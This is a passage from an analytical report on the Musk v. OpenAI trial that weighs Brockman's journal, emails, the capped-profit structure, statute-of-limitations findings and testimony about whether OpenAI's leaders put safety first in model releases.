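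The judge's summary of Brockman's entry was harsher than the original. In the fraud section of her order, available on FindLaw, she wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed to the nonprofit because that would be "a lie". She left out his condition, that it would be a lie if they were doing a B-corp three months later, though she had quoted it in full earlier in the order.

The dates are also a problem for Musk. Brockman and Altman gave their assurances in September, and an entry from November is only indirect evidence of what they intended six weeks earlier. It bears more directly on a January 2018 message in which Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. The jury did not have to decide whether any of this was fraud, because Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial.

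The order is a poor guide to the 2017 negotiations. The judge wrote that the other three founders seemed to prefer adding a for-profit affiliate, and that Musk's proposal was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The "cash cow" phrase comes from a January 2018 email by Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, which Musk forwarded with his approval. The judge mentioned neither the B-corp Musk had set up nor the majority stake he wanted, so a reader who had only the order would think that the others wanted a for-profit company and Musk did not.

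### "What will take me to $1B?"

In September 2017, while the founders were still bargaining, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same set of notes, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

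Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The $29 billion in the headline is $30 billion minus the $1 billion Brockman had once asked himself about.

The line proves that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune while he negotiated a charity's future. He was also discussing an actual offer. With the 11.01 percent in the ownership table Musk was considering, Brockman would have become a billionaire once the company was worth about $9 billion. His later $30 billion stake proves less about 2017 than its size suggests. At the $852 billion valuation that KTVU reported, it is about 3.5 percent of the company, a much smaller share than the one in the table, and nobody in 2017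 could have known what that share would be worth.

Another of Brockman's lines is more ambiguous. A few days after the November meeting, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He may have meant personal wealth, but in the entry for 6 November, Zilis asks how he will raise "the billions" in a nonprofit, meaning the money OpenAI needed for its research. In its January post, OpenAI defended the other passages at length but did not address this line or the $1 billion line.

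Brockman's journal records a financial motive that he and Sutskever had also admitted to Musk in their email of 20 September. In the email, they said the prospect of money had made them too willing to accept Musk's control, but in the journal Brockman saw Musk's terms as a threat to the money. OpenAI's account is that the founders turned Musk down to prevent a dictatorship, which was one of Brockman's reasons, but he also had a financial one.

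### The for-profit, the control and the candour

All four founders favoured a for-profit company at some point in 2017. Altman's position is the least clear. If Musk's remark on the call was accurate, Altman introduced the idea of a B-corp. He then went quiet while Musk was setting one up, said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and by November was telling the others that his views were "weakly held" and mattered less than keeping them happy. The court record supports Altman's claim to Fridman that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI. Musk's account of others turning a charity into a for-profit company is incomplete, because he helped with that effort for about ten weeks.

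Musk had agreed to a for-profit company with a public purpose, a surviving nonprofit and himself in charge, and he withdrew even that offer on 20 September. OpenAI's lawyers can fairly use the episode to show that he had no principled objection to profit, but it does not show that he consented to the company OpenAI later built, which had different owners.

OpenAI alleged in its 2024 timeline that Musk had demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The texts and the ownership table support the claim about equity. The claim about the post rests on an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk. "Absolute control" is incomplete, because he asked for a majority at the start and said it would shrink, though on terms that let him decide when. In its countersuit, OpenAI (2025) said that the others "refused to bow" to these demands, and Brockman told jurors that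 Musk had rejected every proposal to limit his authority, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). These accounts make the others sound firmer than they were, since Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting until 19 September.

OpenAI also says that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. It published no document from 2017 with these claims, so for now they depend on his opponents' memories.

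No one involved appears especially candid in 2017. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret", and Musk certainly knew that they had wanted one in September. But OpenAI also says that the two men "privately considered" removing him from the board in November. At the meeting, they told him about the fundraising plan but not that they wanted him removed.

Musk kept things from them too. In June he had hired Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla, and wrote in an email that OpenAI's people would "want to kill me" but that he had had no choice. In October he told a co-founder of Neuralink that he had "no problem" with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI's account is right, he was asking Brockman and Sutskever to sign a non-solicit agreement that same month.

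*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports Brockman's testimony that he was "devastated" by Musk's ultimatum because "it felt like we were so close". The article dates the ultimatum to 2018, but it came in 2017. Musk said in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and that the others' real goal was a closed company run for maximum profit. He said he kept giving because they assured him that OpenAI would continue as an open-source nonprofit. His account makes their assurances look worse if it is true, but it also helped OpenAI's lawyers, who were arguing that he had known enough to sue years before he did.

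## Why Musk left, and how the for-profit arm was explained afterwards

Musk stayed on OpenAI's board for five months after the 2017 talks broke down. OpenAI announced his departure in February 2018, in a post mostly about its donors. OpenAI said he would "continue to donate and advise the organization" and that, because Tesla was doing more AI work, his leaving the board would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon". *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) repeated that explanation on 21 February.

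A year later, in February 2019, Musk added on Twitter that he had needed to concentrate on engineering problems at Tesla and SpaceX, that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for some of the same people, and that he had disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do. He did not say what the disagreement was. Altman described one in 2024, when he told Fridman that Musk expected OpenAI to fail, wanted total control or a merger with Tesla, and left when the others refused.

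### The emails before the exit

By January 2018 OpenAI's leaders were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), which raises money by selling the public a new digital token. When Altman warned Musk on 21 January that people on the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and said he would consult the whole staff in confidence, Musk replied, "Absolutely."

Ten days later Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count "an imperfect measure". Within 42 minutes Musk wrote to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

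In the same email, Musk refused to support the coin offering, which he thought would make OpenAI lose its credibility. He saw only two ways forward, and perhaps both were needed. One was a major expansion of OpenAI, with far larger donations and a stronger board, and the other was a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. He wrote that either they fixed things and he became much more involved, or he would "drop to near zero and publicly reduce my association".

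Brockman replied that night that he favoured expanding OpenAI. An hour later, Karpathy sent Musk a longer analysis. He estimated that DeepMind was spending perhaps half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford from annual profits of about $20 billion. He wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete on donations. He thought turning it into a for-profit company would attract investors, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors might push in the wrong direction. Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, where its researchers would speed up self-driving cars and the sales would pay for AI.

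Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, writing, "Andrej is exactly right." He called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", but said that even Tesla's chance was small.

Karpathy had also argued that a lab unable to compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse" by publishing its research, because Google could copy it for free. Musk forwarded the email with praise and raised no objection to this argument against openness, though that doesn't mean he agreed with every sentence. Five years later, he complained to interviewers that OpenAI had closed its code.

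In the timeline OpenAI published in December 2024, the entry for January 2018 combines two of Musk's messages into a prediction of certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". On 31 January he still thought expanding OpenAI might work, and the next morning he called Tesla the only path. OpenAI also says that he offered a billion-dollar budget straight away and that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. No public email sets out those terms or shows whether Musk meant an acquisition, as Altman told Fridman, or a looser arrangement.

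OpenAI's 2018 notice omitted that Musk had just declared OpenAI a certain failure. The conflict with Tesla that it cited was real, since Musk had already hired Karpathy away, and OpenAI says he told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. The notice also overstated his support by saying he would "continue to donate". His office had been withholding the quarterly $5 million since August and continued to pay only the rent.

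The emails support Altman's claims that Musk expected failure and wanted Tesla to take a leading role. They also support his remark that "Elon chose to part ways", because Musk had said on what condition he would withdraw. Altman did not mention that Brockman had written in his journal three months earlier that "we want him out". Musk made the demand for total control in the autumn of 2017 and did not repeat it in these emails, although he ran Tesla and would have had a great deal of power over anything attached to it.

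### How OpenAI presented the capped-profit arm

Musk stayed on the board longer than the announcement implied. On 25 March 2018 Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation. She also told him that, in place of the coin offering, Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest and earn up to 50 times their stake. A month later she described it as equity with "a fixed maximum return", held in "a rather unique subsidiary structure". OpenAI had therefore settled on the main idea of the capped-profit arm about a year before it told the public.

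Brockman explained the for-profit arm to Fridman in April 2019, and most of what he said agrees with the earlier documents. He said the need for billions became clear in about 2017. In July of that year, Sutskever had forecast to Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. For the next twelve months, though, Sutskever wanted only about $12 million for equipment and $5 to $6 million to run it, which donors could have covered. Brockman exaggerated when he said OpenAI had looked at every legal structure it could find, but the founders had considered an ordinary company, a B-corp, an arrangement with Tesla and a cryptocurrency sale.

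Altman's stronger claim, that OpenAI had "tried and failed" to raise the money as a nonprofit, is right about the result, since OpenAI fell far short of billions. But "tried" suggests a longer and more wholehearted effort than the founders made. They told Musk in November 2017 that they would try. By 21 January they were discussing the coin offering, and by late March they were designing shares for corporate investors. The attempt to rely on donations alone lasted about ten weeks, and Brockman's journal shows that he and Sutskever preferred a B-corp when it began. On 31 January Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". No public document records how much donors offered or refused.

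Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had considered becoming a for-profit company but feared "that doing so would mean giving up our mission". This is partly true, because the founders did fear what Musk would do with control of AGI. But the draft leaves out that they had negotiated for weeks over shares in a for-profit, and that the talks ended in a quarrel over who would run it.

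The draft also supports what Brockman told Fridman about governance, and gives more detail. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI named Reid Hoffman as both a director and an investor.

The public knew less about the scale of the arrangement. According to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, investors could take more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit received any surplus. OpenAI also moved its staff and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the new company. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, it received rights to up to $20 billion of profit and an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year.

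OpenAI also wrote in the draft that it would focus on developing technology, "not commercial products", though it allowed for some licensing. A year earlier, Altman had shown Microsoft a plan for "a new commercial venture" selling hardware and services for training AI. It is unclear whether he had dropped that plan by the time he wrote to Musk. Either way, Altman's statement to Fridman that the founders had no thought of products can apply only to the first years, because OpenAI had a written commercial plan by March 2018.

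### What former employees said about nonprofit control

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They asked because OpenAI was planning to restructure. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The group included Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger.

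Former OpenAI employees argued in a brief that people had joined OpenAI because of its commitments, and that converting it would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", NBC San Diego reported. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes them as writing that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, that "would fundamentally violate its mission". They said nonprofit control had been essential for recruiting people who cared about safety, according to The Decoder. One of them, Todor Markov, also accused Altman of misleading staff.

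OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, where some of the signatories now worked, and Musk's xAI. This did not answer the argument about control, since a nonprofit can survive as a minority shareholder with no say in the company's decisions. The nonprofit ultimately kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

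Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. Those assertions would be useful for checking interviews, but nobody cross-examined the twelve on them. The 2019 draft confirms their central point. OpenAI wrote there that the nonprofit's board controlled the company and that every employee signed an agreement putting the charter ahead of their own financial stake, but it did not write that this would never change.

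By February 2022 Altman was sharing restructuring plans with Microsoft. One aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control" to reduce the legal risk that arises when a charity benefits private investors. The public record does not show when the staff learned of this.

### What Musk was told, and when

Musk says that OpenAI gradually turned itself into a business and concealed how far it had gone. The messages below are the most directly relevant to that claim.

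| Date | What Musk was told | His known response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman writes that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", and that Altman is working on a new fundraising structure | Tesla is the only path |
| 25 March 2018 | Zilis describes investments with a capped return | None public |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman sends the draft charter | "Sounds fine" |
| 23 April 2018 | Zilis describes equity in a subsidiary | None public |
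| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends draft terms for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit arm | No reply |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman mentions a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft | "Sounds good" |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends the draft announcement and mentions talks on a "multi-billion dollar investment" | No reply |
| 11 March 2019 | Bloomberg reports the new for-profit arm | Asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |

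On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He did not suggest a source for the money or mention legal structure. The email is good evidence that he knew donations would not be enough, but weaker evidence that he approved of what OpenAI did instead.

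The documents contradict any claim that OpenAI hid the existence of a for-profit arm from Musk. If Brockman's message of 31 January misled him about the plan, it did so for less than eight weeks, until Zilis wrote to him about capped returns. Musk thought OpenAI was finished, so he may not have read everything he was sent, but his request of 11 March 2019 shows that he knew of the for-profit arm by then.

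Musk has a better case about the size of the for-profit arm. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". That is defensible as a warning about risk but misleading as a description of the deal, since under the draft terms below Altman's message, the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The judge wrote that no evidence suggested Altman had shared the "specifics" of the profit cap with Musk or told him about the transfer of assets. The first point needs correcting, because the draft included the 100-times figure. The draft also stated that the new company employed most of the staff, but it did not include the total of $250 billion or mention the intellectual property.

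Some of what Musk and Altman discussed cannot be checked. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk about fundraising but said he "would prefer not" to put it in email. They arranged to meet, but no note of that conversation is public.

OpenAI told the court that it had not asked Musk for contributions after he left the board, though he kept paying its rent. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

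Musk's known messages to Altman contain nothing equivalent to "deceived" until 23 October 2022, when he texted that he was "disturbed" to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. "This is a bait and switch," he wrote. He said he had provided almost all of the "seed" and "A" funding and most of the "B" round. Those terms describe investments in a start-up, but he had made donations. He did not yet have his own AI company, so the text is better evidence of a sincere grievance than his 2023 interviews.

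Altman asked Zilis how to answer Musk and wanted to confirm that Musk had once turned down shares. She recalled that he had, but could not remember the details. Altman then wrote to Musk, "I agree this feels bad", and offered him equity again. Musk made the same complaint publicly in a March 2023 tweet about his donations.

### The three cut-off dates

Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, and press reports give three different dates by which he needed to have been still unaware of his claims. Each belongs to a different claim:

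- Breach of charitable trust has a three-year limit, which gives 5 August 2021.
- Unjust enrichment has a two-year limit, which gives 5 August 2022.
- The claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI break its duties has a three-year limit too, but Musk added Microsoft only in November 2024, which gives November 2021.

Before the January 2026 ruling, Musk's side dated his discovery to 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. At trial he dated it to 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*. The "bait and switch" text fits the date he gave at trial. Either date would have made all his claims timely. However, the term sheet, the 2019 announcement and his remark that Microsoft had captured OpenAI all came before every cut-off date.

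Under the test given in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, OpenAI had to show that the alleged harm happened before the cut-off. Musk could still win the point if he had not discovered the harm and "did not know of facts that would have caused a reasonable person" to suspect it. He could therefore lose on this point either because he knew of the harm or because he had seen enough that he should have asked questions. The verdict does not show which reason the jurors relied on.

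FindLaw's article on the verdict states that the jury found Musk was aware that OpenAI was "no longer a nonprofit organization". This is an overstatement, because the jury only had to find that he had suspicions, and the nonprofit still existed.

The finding is compatible with a broken promise. If someone did deceive Musk in 2017, the finding means that he had enough information to suspect it by August 2021 and waited too long to sue.

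## Whether safety came first

Musk and Altman each told the jury that he had acted for safety and that the other wanted money and control. According to Axios, Musk testified that AI might end up "killing us all" unless people with no profit motive controlled it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful.

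Almost anyone in the industry could say that safety comes first, so the claim needs a definition that can be checked against documents. One workable definition is that an organisation has written rules that bind its leaders, lets someone stop a release, gives safety work enough staff and computing power, and accepts delay when safety and speed conflict. Delay is the hardest evidence to fake, because an organisation can write rules and set up committees before it has to give anything up to follow them.

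The trial produced little such evidence, because Musk sued over charity law. Before testimony began, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reported. She also excluded human extinction and the safety details of particular products, according to live updates by Robertson and a colleague. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI arms race* reports that she limited what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could say for Musk's side. Russell told jurors that pursuing AGI was in tension with safety, but that is an opinion about the whole industry, not evidence of what OpenAI did.

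Internal records are scarce too. The January 2026 unsealing included only parts of the main witnesses' depositions, according to The Verge (2026). The trial exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May include no safety review of any model.

### The promises of 2015

Altman made the first promise on 24 June 2015, in his plan for the laboratory, which Musk accepted in full. He wrote that OpenAI would use general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He added, "More generally, safety should be a first-class requirement."

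Altman used the idea of safety in two senses. AI could be safe because people developed it carefully, or because no single company or person controlled it. The founders moved between these two senses for years, and much of what they called concern for safety was about who would control AGI.

That autumn, Altman suggested two ways to put the promise into practice.

| Date | Altman's proposal | Musk's reply | Public evidence of adoption |
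|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Safety as "a first-class requirement" | "Agree on all" | A safety team by the end of 2016, and a safety principle in the 2018 charter |
| October 2015 | A Safety Board, starting with Altman and Musk, as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous | Governance is "critical" and they should discuss it | None |
| 20 November 2015 | Bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" | Objects to the link with Y Combinator and to the pay plan | None |

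The metaphor of a "second key" comes from systems that work only when two people each turn a key. Altman wanted up to three more members to join the Safety Board within a year. He also planned to mention the consent rule in researchers' employment contracts, so staff would have known about it.

No public document shows that OpenAI adopted either proposal. The Verge lists neither the bylaws nor a researcher's contract among the exhibits, so there is no way yet to check whether Altman kept his word. The certificate of incorporation does not settle the question, because its purpose clause did not mention safety until April 2020, when OpenAI rewrote it to include support for efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology.

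OpenAI's directors did not strictly need a special clause, since a nonprofit's board can tell its managers not to release something, but they did need to know that a release was coming. Toner repeated under oath that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal. ChatGPT was probably not the kind of threat to humanity that Altman had in mind in 2015. But his plan did not say who would decide whether a release was dangerous enough to need consent, and directors could hardly raise that question about a product they had not heard of.

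OpenAI mentioned safety in other documents. It had 52 employees in 2016 and counted building a safety team among the year's achievements on its tax return. Its April 2018 charter lists "long-term safety" among its principles. In the term sheet Altman sent Musk that August, OpenAI warned investors that its mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Few companies tell investors anything similar, but ranking the mission above profit does not determine who can hold back a model.

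Brockman also relied on the charter when he promised Fridman in 2019 that OpenAI would not try to "leapfrog" a group that shared its aim and was ahead. In October 2020, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions to spend, and defended taking the money from Microsoft. Altman plainly wanted to catch up with DeepMind. This did not break the promise, because it covered only groups that shared OpenAI's aim, and the founders had distrusted DeepMind from the beginning. But a promise not to race does little to slow a company down if it excludes the leading competitor.

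### What Altman told Murati about a safety review

By 2023 OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board, an internal group, separate from the nonprofit's board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). She said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe.

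Murati gave the most specific evidence about a safety review. In the deposition that jurors watched on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as far as she knew, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

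Murati heard Altman's statement and asked Kwon about it herself, so she is a good witness that the two men told her different things. She is a weaker witness to why their accounts differed. Altman may have lied, or he may have misunderstood a lawyer. Peters does not report Kwon's own version, which would be worth checking next. Murati now runs a competitor, but she does not seem to have exaggerated. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", which is milder than most of the headlines.

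Sutskever made the same accusation in his 2023 memo to the directors, but that does not make him a second witness. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he tells OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but only through "secondhand knowledge", which he now considered "an invitation for further investigation". Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) is not an independent source either, because it relies on the report by Peters.

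The day after the jury watched Murati's testimony, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra.

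Molo's assumption about the release conflicts with what Murati had said. Both could be true only if the review came after the release, and Peters does not say when the review took place. Schizer gave an opinion on facts Molo supplied, so his opinion is not evidence that OpenAI skipped a review.

An earlier episode looks worse for OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that GPT-4 went into use in India before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it, and that this was one of the "red flags" behind Altman's dismissal. Earlier press reports attributed the launch to Microsoft, which was testing the model in its Bing search engine. OpenAI's share of the blame therefore depends on what it knew and allowed, which the public exhibits do not show.

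In March 2023 Altman told Fridman that competitors would "take shortcuts we're not going to take". On this evidence, his claim is incomplete. OpenAI had a review process, and GPT-4 Turbo went through it, but only after Murati checked what Altman had told her and found that the lawyer disagreed. If OpenAI approved the Indian launch, that would contradict his claim outright.

Murati's testimony also makes one of Toner's interview claims more believable, but does not confirm it. Toner said on The TED AI Show that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Murati described him giving inaccurate information about such a process to an executive. Tasha McCauley, Toner's former colleague on the board, testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", but that is also a general statement. Confirming Toner's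 claim would require comparing what Altman told the board about a particular process with the records of that process.

At trial, Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reports him responding to Murati's specific account.

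### Staff, computing power and delays

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. She belonged to the AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. The Superalignment Team worked on keeping AI under human control. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell said she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both teams. According to other press reports, the Superalignment Team ended in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left.

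OpenAI offered members of both teams the chance to look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She testified that without such work it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Dissolving a team does not prove that its work stopped, but Campbell was in a position to know whether she could continue hers at OpenAI.

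OpenAI responded with testimony from Zico Kolter, an AI safety expert who sits on the nonprofit's board and chairs its safety and security committee. He said about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. He listed teams that build guardrails, prepare for severe risks, train models to follow human values and write the rules for how models should behave. He also said other teams now do some of the research that two dissolved teams used to do.

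The figure of 200 is hard to interpret without the size of the whole workforce and comparable figures for earlier years. Kolter also gave more useful evidence, saying his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". A committee of outside directors that can hold up a release is the closest thing in the public record to the "second key" Altman proposed in 2015. But Kolter described only requests, and Lopatto and Field do not report which models he meant, whether OpenAI agreed or how long any delays lasted. If OpenAI did agree, these are the only examples from the trial of it giving up speed for safety at the request of a body responsible for safety.

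OpenAI made its most measurable promise about resources in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment Team. It said it would give the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Leike said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI's internal records of who used its computers would settle whether it kept the promise, but none appear among the listed exhibits, so we can't check this from the court record.

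OpenAI's side asked Campbell under cross-examination whether AI development needed huge amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." This disagreement matters more than the head count because it affects whether the money from Microsoft served safety. It did if OpenAI can fulfil its mission only by building the most powerful models, but if Campbell is right, much of the money went to something other than safety.

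OpenAI also publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, according to TechCrunch. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight". But the company declined to tell TechCrunch how it now approaches aligning AGI with human aims.

### Musk and the race with DeepMind

Musk feared AI long before he sued OpenAI or started a competing company. In November 2015 he told Altman that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and that he could not be "lukewarm" about the new laboratory. In April 2016 he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

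Musk usually responded to this fear by demanding more speed. In 2016 he complained that a nonprofit lacked urgency, and in January 2018 he called for "immediate and dramatic action" to keep up with Google. That December he told Altman that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis [Hassabis]". He does not ask for a safety test, a review or a delay in any of his messages on The Verge's list.

In February 2018, around the time Musk left OpenAI's board, Zilis texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that Musk underestimated his own power to do it. Musk replied, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." In the same exchange he said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

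Musk's emails rest on a serious argument that helping a competitor catch up may be the safest thing anyone can do if the alternative is one careless company controlling AGI. Altman used the same argument when he told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to match DeepMind, so Musk cannot consistently treat it as concern for safety in his own emails and as greed in Altman's.

OpenAI's leaders thought Musk's control was a danger. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that his co-founders asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Although Altman was under oath, the account rests on his memory, and he is Musk's opponent in the case.

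Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified on 13 May about a clash with Musk over speed and safety. Achiam was a safety researcher at OpenAI in February 2018, when Musk said goodbye to staff at a meeting and talked about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first. "It sounded like he wanted to race toward AGI," Achiam said, and he thought this "obviously unsafe and reckless". WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* reports that he interrupted Musk to warn that developing AGI at Tesla could come at the expense of safety. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam testified.

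Musk had already told the jury that he never called anyone a jackass, though he might have said "don't be a jackass". Achiam has reasons to favour OpenAI, since Lopatto and Field report that he holds millions of dollars in its shares and has sold more than $10 million worth. But he said that 50 or 60 people were in the room, and that at the next meeting Dario Amodei, then a colleague, gave him a trophy for standing up to Musk. The trophy is shaped like the back half of a donkey. OpenAI's lawyers brought it to court, but it did not go into evidence during Achiam's testimony.

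The trophy supports Achiam's account of the insult, since his colleagues would hardly have made the joke if nothing of the kind had happened. It is weaker evidence of what Musk had said about AGI. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) says Musk called the "safety team 'jackasses'", but Achiam described an insult to one person.

### Musk's sworn answers about xAI

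In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,100 people signed the letter, which warned of an "out-of-control race", according to TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed that he was starting an AI company. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures.

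Robertson writes that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, while TechCrunch says he was already launching it. Press reports from April 2023 say the company was registered in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter, which supports TechCrunch's account. Starting a company did not break the terms of the letter, and xAI did not release its first chatbot until that November. But Musk was asking his competitors to stop while he prepared to compete with them, and his answer does not explain why he kept quiet about those plans.

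Lawyers also asked about the letter in Musk's deposition, which Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides as OpenAI Case Nears Trial* dates to September 2025. "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT," he said. He was referring to lawsuits against OpenAI, and no court had upheld their claims when the transcript came out in February 2026. We can also learn little about Grok's design from the comparison, because Musk testified at trial that xAI was the smallest of the main AI companies, and a chatbot with fewer users will tend to face fewer lawsuits whether or not it is safer.

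Under cross-examination, Musk agreed that operating as a for-profit "creates some safety risk" for an AI company. Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said "Yes", according to Bloomberg. This admission against his own interest weakens his claim that OpenAI cannot be safe because it seeks a profit. Musk added that he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company. That is a consistent position on charity law, but being for-profit from the start doesn't make a company any safer.

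When Savitt asked what he knew of OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered by pointing to the profit motive. Asked about its "safety card", he replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The usual term is "system card", meaning a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes its own and calls them "model cards". Ars Technica counts the answer among Musk's worst moments. His answer is partly excusable because Savitt used an informal term, but he still showed no knowledge of the safety procedures he was criticising.

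Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI. No record of the conversation appears in press accounts of the trial, so the claim cannot be checked for now.

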